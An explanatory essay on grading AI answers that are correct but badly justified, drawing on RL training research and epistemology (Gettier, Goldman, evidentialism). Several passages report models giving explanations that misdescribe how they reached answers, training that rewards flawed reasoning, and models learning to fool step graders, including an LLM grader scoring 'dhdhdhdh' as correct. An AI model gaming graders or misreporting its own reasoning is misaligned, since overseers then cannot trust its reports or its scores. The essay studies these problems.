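# Grading AI answers that are right for the wrong reasons

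## What graders of AI answers can check

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question correctly but support the answer badly. It may give no reasons, or its reasons may contain a mistake, be irrelevant to the question, or have played no part in producing the answer. Developers grade huge numbers of model answers to measure and train their models. In mathematics and science they mostly grade the final answer alone, so a correct answer earns full marks even if it is badly supported. Whether it should is partly a practical question and partly a philosophical one, because theories of knowledge have long struggled to account for beliefs that are true only by luck.

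Take the question "What is 36 + 59?" and four models that all reply 95:

- One model works in columns. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, and reads off 95.
- Another replies "95" and shows no working.
- Another writes that 6 + 9 = 14, that 30 + 50 = 81, and that 14 + 81 = 95. It has two sums wrong, and the errors cancel.
- The remaining model prints the column method, carried 1 and all, but got to 95 by a different route.

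Claude can describe a method it did not use. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, followed the model's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out the last digit exactly. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

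Graders of AI answers face nearly the same choice as physics teachers, who disagree about how to mark a correct answer when the working is wrong or missing. *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices* (Marshman, Maries and colleagues, 2016) reports how 43 graduate teaching assistants marked two solutions to a problem about a stone whirling on a string. Both solutions ended at the correct force, 1292 newtons. One student drew a diagram and explained the working, which revealed two mistakes that cancelled out. The other wrote three lines with no explanation. Marking as if for a quiz, the assistants gave the bare solution 8.3 out of 10 on average and the explained one 7.1. The same three lines appear in the explained solution, so the student who wrote only those lines may have made the same mistakes without showing them. Nine assistants defended the bare solution because they could tell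 what the student had done, and nine complained that they could not.

### The answer, the stated support and the actual basis

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three things: the final answer (here, 95), the stated support (any reasons, steps or sources the output gives for that answer), and the actual basis (whatever in the model's processing produced it).

A grader can read the final answer and the stated reasons in the text of an output. The model reached that answer through billions of internal computations, and the text is at best a report of them. If two models write out the column method in identical words but only one used it, a grader who reads only the words has to give them the same mark.

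Researchers can sometimes find the actual basis for an answer by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the answer changes. Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model had used the state as an intermediate step. But in 2025 it took a person a few hours to understand the computation behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and even then the method captured only a fraction of it. That is too slow for grading millions of training outputs.

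The reasoning stated in an answer is easier to see, but still hard to check. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected three leading models' solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions. The models wrote these 237 solutions in numbered steps. Physicists reviewed most of the solutions, and a pair of language models separately reviewed all of them. The two reviews agreed on whether the final answer was right in 95.6% of cases, and on whether the reasoning contained any error in 79.3%. When both sets of reviewers identified a faulty step, they chose the same one only about half the time.

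After settling the disagreements, the team counted 130 solutions with a right answer and sound reasoning, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 flawed positives, which have a right answer but at least one invalid step in the stated reasoning. They then had eight language models look for errors in the reasoning, with and without a trusted answer key. The key raised the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models caught by an average of 30 percentage points. It did not detectably help them catch flawed positives. The catch rate for those fell by 8 points, but with only 24 cases, the true change could be anywhere from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise.

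To test how much the graders relied on the key, Yeadon and colleagues gave them solutions with wrong answers and a false key that matched those answers. The share of these solutions that the graders flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key, and also lower than with no key. Fable 5, the best of the eight graders without a key, went from flagging 83% to flagging 19%. Graders can reasonably trust a correct key, but 16 of the 99 questions that the team examined closely came with a defective one. Flagging solutions only when their answers differ from the key, without checking the reasoning, would have beaten the graders' average accuracy on the full set but caught none of the flawed positives.

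The argument for the answer itself failed in only two of those 24 cases. Of the other errors, eight were in explorations that the model abandoned or passages that it repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips too small to change the result. One of the two serious cases concerned a mute on the bridge of a violin. Part of the question asked whether a certain resonance frequency moves up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude decreases, which explains the wrong quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. A grader who deducted marks for every false step would have caught this error, but would also have deducted marks for the 22 that hardly matter.

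### A score describes a model and a reward changes it

When developers use a grade for evaluation, it counts toward a test score, so an overgenerous grade misleads whoever reads the score but doesn't change the model. In training, developers use the grade as a reward, which does change the model.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, usually of the final answer, decides the reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model this way on mathematics and code. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) breaks the procedure into four steps. The model writes several responses to one question. A checker assigns each response a reward. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the model to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

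The adjustment applies to the whole response. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Patel interviewed in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, describes a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, three of which reach the correct answer. Training then makes every word of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw" because training applies a single mark to every part of a long piece of work. So if the model that wrote 6 + 9 = 14 is rewarded for answering 95, it becomes more likely to write 6 + 9 = 14 again.

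Training on many questions should undo some of the damage done by rewarding a bad step. A model that keeps writing 6 + 9 = 14 will get most other sums wrong and lose reward on them. The bad steps most likely to survive are those that often accompany right answers, such as a lucky guess from a short list or a rule of thumb that happens to fit the training questions. *FAPO* (2025), a study of flawed positives in training, reports that they reinforce unreliable reasoning because they earn the same reward as sound solutions. It also reports that they help early in training, by letting a model reach right answers before it can produce fully correct solutions.

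Almost all of the teaching assistants in the study by Marshman and colleagues said that grading should help students learn, but most graded mainly for correctness. When they graded the same two solutions as homework, the gap shrank, with 7.1 for the bare solution and 6.7 for the explained one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Outcome-only and justification-sensitive grading

Outcome-only grading scores an output solely by whether its final answer is correct. In the evaluations for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a program extracts the model's boxed answer and tests whether it equals the known one. All four versions of 95 would pass. Graders that could read the working may be told to disregard it. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) instructs its language-model grader to "judge only by comparing the student's conclusion and the ground truth answer". Such checks are attractive because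 they require few resources, give the same verdict every time, and leave little to argue about.

Justification-sensitive grading also considers how well an answer is supported. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind called derivation-adjusted accuracy. It counts a solution only if the answer is correct and the solution did not replace the essential step with a shortcut, such as trying numbers in a quadratic equation until some fit. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers turned out to be shortcuts. The adjustment can change how models rank. GPT-5.5 had more correct answers than Kimi K3 (48.1% against 46.9%), but Kimi K3 led after the adjustment (41.7% against 38.0%). That reversal is uncertain because the automatic judge used for the adjustment agreed with human experts on only about three-quarters of solutions.

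How to grade an answer also depends on what the grader wants from its justification. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimates their size, searches nearby, and multiplies until a sequence matches. They class this as a shortcut, since the question was meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the multiplication proves the answer. A grader who cares whether the support is sound should therefore pass it, but one who wants to know whether the model can do number theory should not.

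A reward can also depend on how well an answer is supported. In *VeriLogic* (2026), a method for training models on logic problems, the model submits proofs with its verdicts, and a checker accepts or rejects each proof. If the model correctly judges a statement to be true but its proof fails, it earns one point for the verdict and none for the proof or for consistency between the two. The checker does not examine every sentence of the written reasoning around the proof.

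Many kinds of answers have no formal proof to check. For these, developers often use a reward model, which is trained to score outputs, and use the scores to train another model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the most common kind, which is trained on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. If two answers to the same question score a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). This is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when the first is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to better fit the recorded preferences. Other reward models are trained to predict whether the final answer is correct, but Lambert notes that their training labels do not capture errors in reasoning.

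A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, either alongside the final answer or instead of it. The usual labels are 1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one. In the working with the cancelling errors, it should mark 6 + 9 = 14 and 30 + 50 = 81 as incorrect and 14 + 81 = 95 as correct.

DeepSeek did not grade the steps, though that looks like the obvious remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as one reason that a model can learn to write incorrect steps that look correct to the step grader. Karpathy told Patel about a training run in which a language model did the grading and the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the grader rated as certainly right. A check against a known answer is much harder to fool. Lu and colleagues still use a language model as the checker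 but give it a full worked solution to compare against. This helps it notice bad reasoning behind a right answer, but someone has to supply the worked solutions.

Human graders can also overlook the reasoning behind an answer, even when instructed to mark it. In *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (2021), Marshman, Sayer and colleagues gave physics teaching assistants a marking scheme that put weight on the problem-solving process, and had them discuss its benefits during a semester-long course. Many still did not require students to show evidence of understanding.

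The answers in all these cases are right. Checkers make a different error when they accept a wrong output, as when weak tests pass a faulty program. In the main experiment of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a stricter set of tests contradicted some of the rewarded passes, and nearly half of those passes had gone to code that was actually wrong.

Anyone who grades a right answer with poor support must therefore decide whether it deserves credit and what crediting it will teach the model. Philosophers disagree over the kind of justification relevant to the first question, with some looking to the reliability of the method and others to the evidence. The second question concerns training, and considering it can justify a different grade. A bare "95" gives a shopper everything she needs, but a developer who rewards it cannot tell which method of addition the reward has strengthened.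 A flawed solution may deserve few marks in an examination but still be worth rewarding in a model that has not yet produced a sound one.

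## Gettier's cases: justified, true and right by luck

Someone who calls a coin toss correctly did not know how the coin would land, because she had no good reason for her belief. This suggests a definition of knowledge: a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that this definition fails, because a belief can meet all three conditions and still be true only by luck. His argument matters for grading because the definition resembles a strict marking scheme that gives full marks to a correct answer with good reasons.

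### The ten coins and the Ford

Gettier makes two assumptions about justification. First, a person can be justified in believing something false, since good evidence sometimes misleads. Second, if she is justified in believing one claim and correctly deduces another from it, she is justified in believing the second claim too.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job and happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, but he doesn't know either fact.

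Smith's conclusion is true, and he believes it. He is also justified, because he had strong evidence for what he believed about Jones and made no mistake in the deduction. Yet he does not seem to know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, while he based it on a count of Jones's coins.

In the second case, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith doesn't know where his friend Brown is. He picks Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk at random, and for each place he forms the statement that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is there. An either-or statement is true if at least one half is true, so all three follow from Jones's owning a Ford, and Smith accepts them. But Jones no longer owns a Ford and is driving a rented car, while Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. The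 Barcelona statement is therefore true, though Smith has the same justification for it as for the other two, which are false.

Nearly every philosopher who has considered the Ford case agrees that Smith lacks knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*. Such examples are much older than Gettier's paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives one from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who wrote around 770. People looking for water on a hot day see a mirage, walk to the spot, and find real water there under a rock.

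### Guesses, bad reasoning and Gettier cases

Many correct answers are lucky in simpler ways. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a card player called Dylan likes jacks, so he believes that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts. He is right, but he had one chance in 32 and no justification, so it was a lucky guess.

Other people have bad reasons. The model that reached 95 through two cancelling mistakes also reasoned badly, and anyone who checked its working would find the fault.

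Smith, by contrast, reasoned well. He trusted someone in a position to know, counted the coins, and made a valid deduction. His is a Gettier case because an examiner checking his reasoning would find nothing to mark down unless she already knew who was getting the job.

Most AI answers that people call Gettier cases are guesses or bad reasoning. The solution about the violin mute, for instance, was poorly justified from the start. The label matters because the remedies differ. A grader can expose a guess by asking for reasons, and bad reasoning by checking them, but neither step would expose a case like Smith's, because his reasons were good.

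Luck does not always prevent knowledge. Suppose a bank robber's mask slips and the teller sees that he is the president of the bank. She was lucky to get that evidence, but once she had it, she was not right by accident. The philosopher Mylan Engel calls this evidential luck. He contrasts it with veritic luck, where a person's belief is true by accident even given her evidence, as Smith's was. A model whose search happens to turn up the right document has evidential luck, and a grader has no reason to mark its answer down for that.

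### Three attempts to rule out luck

The simplest repair, which Michael Clark proposed in 1963, is to add that the belief must not rest on a false premise. This deals with both of Gettier's cases, because Smith reasons from a false belief about the job in one and about the car in the other.

As it stands, the condition is too strict. If Smith is sitting in a café in Barcelona with Brown, and still wrongly believes that Jones owns a Ford, he has two separate grounds for thinking that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. The first is false, but he can see Brown there, so he surely knows that the whole claim is true. Defenders can reply that only false premises that the justification needs should count.

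An example from Brian Skyrms, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that this version is still too lenient. Pete knows that matches of a certain brand have always lit when struck, and that he is holding one, so he concludes that it will light. His match is defective and friction could never light it, but a burst of radiation ignites it just as he strikes. All of Pete's premises are true, yet he is right by luck. A defender might answer that Pete also made the unstated assumption that his match was normal. But people rely on many unstated assumptions, and if any false one kept them from knowing something, they would know much less than they seem to.

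Peter Klein argues that a false premise can be harmless even when the conclusion depends on it. A man believes he has an appointment on Monday because he remembers his secretary telling him so on Friday, but the secretary told him on Thursday. Klein thinks the man knows about the appointment, since the day of the conversation makes no difference. Critics respond that the man must also believe, correctly, that his secretary told him at some point, and that this true belief is enough to support his conclusion. Either way, a grader who failed every answer with a false premise would fail this one. Several flawed positives in the physics solutions contained equally harmless slips.

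Another repair requires a belief to be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Duncan Pritchard made this more precise in 2005 using possible worlds, which are ways that things might have gone. On his account, a true belief is lucky if it is false in most nearby possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Brown might easily have been in Madrid that day, and Smith would then have believed something false.

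Juan Comesaña objects that people can know things they might easily have got wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In his example, Judy is directing guests to a Halloween party. She gives everyone the same correct directions, but the host has arranged to move the party if Judy sees Michael. One guest very nearly comes in a realistic Michael costume but decides against it. He gets the right directions and seems to know where the party is, yet if he had worn the costume, his belief would have been false.

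A defender of safety can say that the world in which he wears the costume is not near enough in the relevant respect, but she then has to explain which respects are relevant. Timothy Williamson, who thinks knowledge requires safety, accepts that we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can decide whether their belief is safe. If so, safety would be little help to a grader in doubtful cases.

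A belief can also be safe and still true by luck. Avram Hiller and Ram Neta change the Ford case so that Smith concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Brown has no musical talent, so there is no realistic chance that the statement is false. But Smith knows nothing about Brown's talent. He believes the statement because of his mistake about the Ford, so he is no less lucky to be right than before. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard argues that a theory of knowledge needs a condition on ability as well as one on luck. Smith would fail the ability condition, because no ability of his explains why he is right.

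Safety needs a further adjustment for mathematics. The sum of 36 and 59 is 95 in every possible world, so a belief that it is 95 could not have been false, even if it began as a guess. The natural fix is to ask whether the same method could easily have given a wrong answer to a similar question. A grader can test this by changing the numbers.

In 2007, Ernest Sosa set out an account of knowledge that centres on ability. He compares a believer to an archer. Suppose one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back onto the target. The shot hits, but not because it was skilful. Sosa calls a success "apt" if it comes from skill, and he identifies knowledge with apt belief. Smith reasons skilfully, but the rented car misleads him and his belief is true only because Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so it is not apt.

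The best-known difficulty for this view is a case set in a county full of fake barns, which are only fronts but look real from the road. Henry drives through, happens to look at the one real barn, and believes that it is a barn. He reached this true belief through his eyesight and his ability to recognise barns, so it looks apt. Yet he hardly seems to know that it is a barn, since he would have believed the same of any of the fakes.

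Some of Sosa's defenders reply that Henry does not have the ability to recognise barns in that county. Others say that he has it, but that his success there owes more to luck than to the ability. Sosa himself accepts that Henry knows, and tries to explain the intuition that Henry doesn't know by saying that Henry lacks a further, reflective kind of knowledge. A similar disagreement could arise over a model that uses a rule of thumb and scores well on a test with no questions where the rule fails. Whether the score shows competence depends on which other questions the grader has in mind.

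Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that repairs of this kind will keep failing if they add only a condition that a false belief could also meet. Her method is to start with a justified false belief that meets the new condition, then change the story so that the belief is true by luck. For example, Mary, who has good eyesight, looks into the living room and thinks she sees her husband, but she is looking at his brother, who resembles him. Now suppose her husband is also in the room, unnoticed. Her belief that he is there is true, but she still does not know it. Sosa's account is meant to avoid this problem by requiring that the believer's skill explain why the belief is true.

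Requiring justification that guarantees truth would also avoid the problem, but people would then know almost nothing about the world, because ordinary evidence about it never rules out every possible mistake.

### Sartwell's case for true belief alone

In papers published in 1991 and 1992, Crispin Sartwell argued that knowledge is merely true belief, so it is a mistake to require justification. This is the closest philosophers have come to defending outcome-only grading, though he was writing about people, not tests.

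In *‘Knowledge is True Belief’ Rebutted*, Aikin (2010) sets out Sartwell's argument that knowledge is true belief and replies to it. Sartwell begins with people who seem to know things they cannot justify. Someone struggling with a mathematics problem suddenly sees the solution but has no proof. A parent correctly believes her son is innocent of murder despite growing evidence against him. Sartwell does not think these examples prove his view, but he thinks they shift some of the burden of proof onto his opponents.

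Sartwell's main argument starts from the question of why people value justification. If they value it as a means to true beliefs, it is a way of testing for knowledge rather than part of knowledge. If they value it for its own sake, inquiry has two separate goals, truth and justification, which can conflict. He concludes that this would make knowledge an incoherent notion.

Aikin replies that the solver's flash of insight draws on training, and so may be justified. He thinks the parent does not know. Her friends may let her say that she does, because arguing would be unkind, but a jury would want her reasons. He compares her to Carl, a gambler who loves the number three, bets his house on it and wins. The casino will pay Carl whatever his reasons were, but his wife is unlikely to agree that he knew he would win.

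Aikin concedes the first half of the main argument but rejects the second. Being a good sport requires both playing well and playing by the rules. A player can do one without the other, which makes being a good sport difficult but not incoherent. Aikin also objects that anyone who accepts Sartwell's view must suppose that she knows everything she believes, which leaves no room for modesty.

The half that Aikin concedes matters more to graders. A grader with a reliable answer key can tell whether an answer is true without the model's reasons. She may still want them as evidence of how the model will do on questions for which she has no key.

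Everyday speech gives Sartwell some support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want to know how many would answer "Vienna". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues found in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) that much research on language models treats knowledge the same way. Researchers give a model an incomplete sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and credit it with knowing the fact if it supplies the right word.

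Even Sartwell's standard is stricter than marking one answer to one question. He held that a guess is not a belief, and that a real belief belongs to a system of related beliefs. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a test for models. A model believes a statement if it gives the statement high confidence, believes whatever follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. A model that answers "Berlin" to one wording of a question and "Hamburg" to another would fail. A grader could approximate this test by asking many related questions, without reading the model's reasons.

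### When the reasons pass every check

Justification-sensitive grading catches many guesses and mistakes, but it cannot catch every lucky answer. Suppose someone asks a model on a Sunday whether the city museum will open the next day. The model says it will, because the museum's official website lists Monday hours. The grader confirms that the site is official, that it lists those hours, and that the museum did open, so she gives full marks. But the website was out of date. The museum had decided to close on Mondays from that week on, and opened that Monday only because it was a public holiday.

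A stricter grader might check whether the listed hours were still in force and find that they were not. But she would accept the answer if the model had instead reasoned that the museum has opened on each of the past fifty Mondays. This is true and is good evidence, but the conclusion is correct only because of the holiday. The same reasoning would have given a wrong answer about the following Monday.

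Zagzebski's recipe produces an example like this for any marking scheme with checks that a wrong answer could pass. It fails only when the scheme requires reasons that guarantee the answer. A valid proof from true premises cannot have a false conclusion, so a grader who has confirmed the premises and the steps can rule out this kind of luck. Few questions outside mathematics and logic allow such proofs.

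These cases may be more common than graders realize, since they are hard to notice. Engel points out, in a debate that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that many Gettier cases would go unnoticed by the people in them. Pete would need a Geiger counter to discover why his match lit. The museum's grader would have no reason to look further once she had marked the answer correct. She could find out whether it was right by luck by asking about several other Mondays, which tests whether the method is safe and does not require a closer reading of the reasons.

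Rewarding a lucky answer of this kind in training probably does little damage. Rewarding the museum answer encourages the model to rely on an official website or a long record, which both usually lead to the truth. If the model had said "open" without looking anything up, the same reward would have encouraged guessing. The two answers are equally lucky in one sense, since each is right because of the holiday, but a developer has good reason to reward only the one based on evidence.

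### Right actions with wrong explanations

Research on language models has also taken up the idea of epistemic luck. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a model choose settings for a compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, to make programs run faster, and explain each choice. Its choices improved performance 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measured changes only 41% of the time. If both figures cover the same attempts, then in at least 31% of them the model improved performance but gave an explanation that the measurements did not support.

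On a test program called jacobi-2d, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 proposed a change intended to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. Over ten rounds the program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so something else had produced the improvement. Chacón Sartori compares this to a Gettier case and, in Sosa's terms, calls such successes accurate but not apt.

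The comparison fits the early rounds better than the later ones. At the start, the model may have had good grounds to expect fewer cache misses, just as Pete had good grounds to expect his match to light. After several rounds with no change in the rate, the evidence counted against the explanation, and repeating it was bad reasoning.

The pattern reversed in a second task, where the model adjusted the settings used to train a neural network. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, while its actions succeeded 60% of the time. In one round it correctly diagnosed why training had become unstable, but the error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17 after it applied its remedy. The model would have scored higher on the compiler task if graded only on results, but much higher on the training task if graded only on explanations.

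Even the explanation scores can be affected by luck, because an explanation counts as correct if the measurement it mentions changes as predicted, even by coincidence. Chacón Sartori allows for an error of 10 to 15 percentage points in these scores and notes that two tasks cannot show how common either pattern is.

The successful compiler choices also may not have been lucky. Chacón Sartori suggests that the model had learned sound rules of thumb about compilers from its training data. If so, its choices succeeded through something like skill, and only its explanations were faulty. Comparing its choices with random settings would help settle this, because a 72% success rate means little if most settings speed programs up. If the model did clearly better than chance, a programmer who only wanted faster code could reasonably rely on its choices and ignore its explanations.

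## Reliabilism and evidentialism on what deserves credit

Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, while evidentialists hold that it is justified when it fits the believer's evidence. A similar difference separates a programmer who relies on a model's compiler settings because they usually work from a colleague who won't use a setting until someone explains it. Neither reliabilists nor evidentialists would credit a wild guess or a sum in which two errors cancel. They disagree about a source that is nearly always right but can't give reasons.

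### Goldman's reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, tried to explain what makes a belief justified without using words such as "reason" or "grounds", which already contain the idea of justification. He first rejected some other theories, including one that counts a belief as justified if it could not possibly be false. Goldman imagines Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth because his reasoning is hopelessly muddled. Mathematical truths cannot be false, so this theory counts Nelson's belief as justified, though it plainly is not. Goldman concludes that the theory fails because it leaves out why Nelson holds the belief. Nelson is in much the same position as the model that reached 95 through two wrong sums.

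Goldman then compares what causes good and bad beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while eyesight, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He concludes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it.

Reasoning needs its own rule, because even perfect logic can produce falsehoods from false premises. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its conclusions are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. His basic theory has two clauses:

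- A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, such as seeing.
- A belief is also justified if it results from a conditionally reliable process and the beliefs that went into the process were themselves justified.

The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman does not say how reliable it must be, because the ordinary idea of justification is vague on that point. He thinks justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat 30 yards away is better justified than someone who glimpses one in the distance. The believer need not be able to defend the belief. A person who learned a fact from good evidence but has forgotten the evidence can still be justified in believing it.

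Goldman admits in a note that his clauses can count a conclusion as justified even when the long chain of reasoning behind it is unreliable. Suppose a model writes a solution in 20 steps, and each step independently has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%, but the conclusion still qualifies as justified under his clauses because every step comes from a fairly reliable process. Goldman replies that he is describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without thinking about such chains, and that a stricter theory might avoid the problem.

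On a reliabilist view, the credit due to an answer depends on the process that produced it, which lies outside the text. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes a similar point with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can reach this sentence by using a calibrated instrument, while a language model can produce it simply because such reports often contain numbers like this. The sentence may be true in both cases, but only the laboratory's figure would have changed if the sample had contained more lead. Reynolds draws the same contrast between a model that runs its code and fixes what fails and one that writes the code once without running it. The second model has no check on its code, even when the first attempt happens to work.

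### Having good reasons and believing for those reasons

In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) defend the view that an attitude toward a statement (belief, disbelief or suspended judgment) is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. Nobody has evidence that the number of ducks in the world is even rather than odd, so the justified attitude is to suspend judgment. By this standard, a model that answered "even" would deserve no credit, whether or not it was right, and a model that said it could not tell would deserve full credit.

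According to evidentialism, whether a belief is justified depends on the evidence a person has, however carelessly she gathered it. Feldman and Conee discuss a young physicist who is so absorbed in admiring his own paper that he fails to hear a colleague's devastating objection. If he is unaware of the objection, his evidence has not changed, so he is as justified in believing his theory as he was before. They accept that he may lack intellectual integrity, but treat that as a fact about his character. Similarly, a model that relied on a museum's outdated website could be justified in its answer even if a better search would have found the new opening hours.

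Someone can also have good evidence for a belief but hold it for some other reason. In one example, Alfred is justified in believing one statement, and in believing that if it is true, a second is too. He believes the second, but only because he likes the sound of the sentence. Feldman and Conee accept that this belief is justified, because it fits his evidence. But they say it is not "well-founded", because he does not hold it on the basis of that evidence. Philosophers use the term "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it.

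A well-founded belief must be justified, and the person must base it on evidence that she has and that the belief fits. She must also have no larger body of evidence that the belief fails to fit, which rules out selective use of evidence. A doctor's faith in a drug is not well-founded if she bases it on one favourable trial but knows of five better trials in which the drug failed.

The model that prints the column method but adds in some other way resembles Alfred, because it does not base its answer on the support it gives. A grader can still check the columns and base her own belief on them, so the printed working gives her good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95, however the model added. But the working may mislead her about how the model will add next time.

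### Norman the clairvoyant

In 1980, Laurence BonJour challenged reliabilism with the case of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. The power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, but he has no other evidence of where the President is.

Norman's belief is justified under Goldman's two clauses, because a reliable process produced it. BonJour thinks it is unjustified, since from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch. Feldman and Conee agree with BonJour. They accept that the belief's reliable cause is significant, and that the belief may merit a favourable description such as "objectively probable", but they deny that it is well-founded.

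A reliabilist can respond that eyesight works much the same way. People who look at a book simply find themselves believing that a book is there. If their belief is well-founded and Norman's is not, evidentialists need to explain the difference. Feldman and Conee's explanation depends on whether clairvoyance involves conscious experience. If it doesn't, Norman has nothing like the visual experience that gives people evidence that a book is there. If it does come with images, he still lacks the background evidence that supports ordinary sight. From childhood, people find that what they see agrees with their other senses and with what others tell them, whereas Norman has never confirmed any of his visions.

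Goldman's paper suggests another reply. He had noticed a similar problem with Jones, whose parents tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are false. The story is untrue and his memories are accurate, but he has excellent reason to trust his parents, so he is not justified if he ignores them and keeps believing his memories. Goldman therefore added the condition that the person must have no other reliable process available that would have made him give up the belief if he had used it. Weighing the evidence he already has is one such process. Norman could ask himself why he is so sure about the President, find no reason, and give up the belief.

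But Jones has strong evidence against his memories, while Norman may have no evidence either way about his power, so it is less clear that careful thought would change Norman's mind. An evidentialist could add that a reliabilist who requires people to weigh their evidence has conceded most of the argument. Goldman can answer that, on his theory, weighing evidence matters because it is itself a reliable process.

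Philosophers still disagree about how reliabilists should respond. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several later replies fail and proposes one based on higher-order defeat, which occurs when reasons to doubt a belief's source remove the belief's justification. Others criticise BonJour's argument instead. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that it depends on a questionable idea of rationality and responsibility. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, rejects the assumption that a person's point of view is easy to separate from her psychological processes.

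A model with an excellent record and no usable explanation is much like Norman. Suppose a model predicts which pumps in a waterworks will fail within a month. It gives no reasons, and engineers who study its internal computation can't interpret it. Over two years, 190 of its 200 warnings prove correct.

When the model gave its first warning, a reliabilist could already have said that it came from a reliable process, although nobody knew that yet. An evidentialist would have said that the engineers had no reason to believe the warning. After two years, the record is evidence, and both of them would let the engineers act on the next warning. Goldman makes the same point about an imaginary world in which wishes usually come true. If people there had learned this from experience and reasoned from it, their beliefs would be justified in the ordinary way.

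Reliabilism and evidentialism may still disagree about whether the model's own output is justified, but the engineers do not have to settle that before replacing a pump. They need a record of how often the model's warnings were right, because without one they could not tell it from a model that gave equally confident warnings and was usually wrong.

### How the description changes the reliability

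A model's track record supports its next warning only if that warning is of the same kind as the earlier ones. If a waterworks buys pumps from a new manufacturer, its model may still be reliable at "predicting pump failures" but unreliable at "predicting failures in the new pumps". Reliabilists have to say which description matters when judging a warning about a new pump.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that produces her belief that a maple is there can be described as seeing, as judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, because the window is solid. People are fairly reliable at seeing things but generally unreliable at identifying trees behind solid obstructions. All three descriptions are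 true, so reliabilism has no definite verdict on Smith's belief until someone specifies which one counts.

Goldman had already raised this difficulty in 1979. He noted that a process can be described so narrowly that the description covers only one occasion. The process is then either completely reliable or completely unreliable, so a lucky guess counts as completely reliable.

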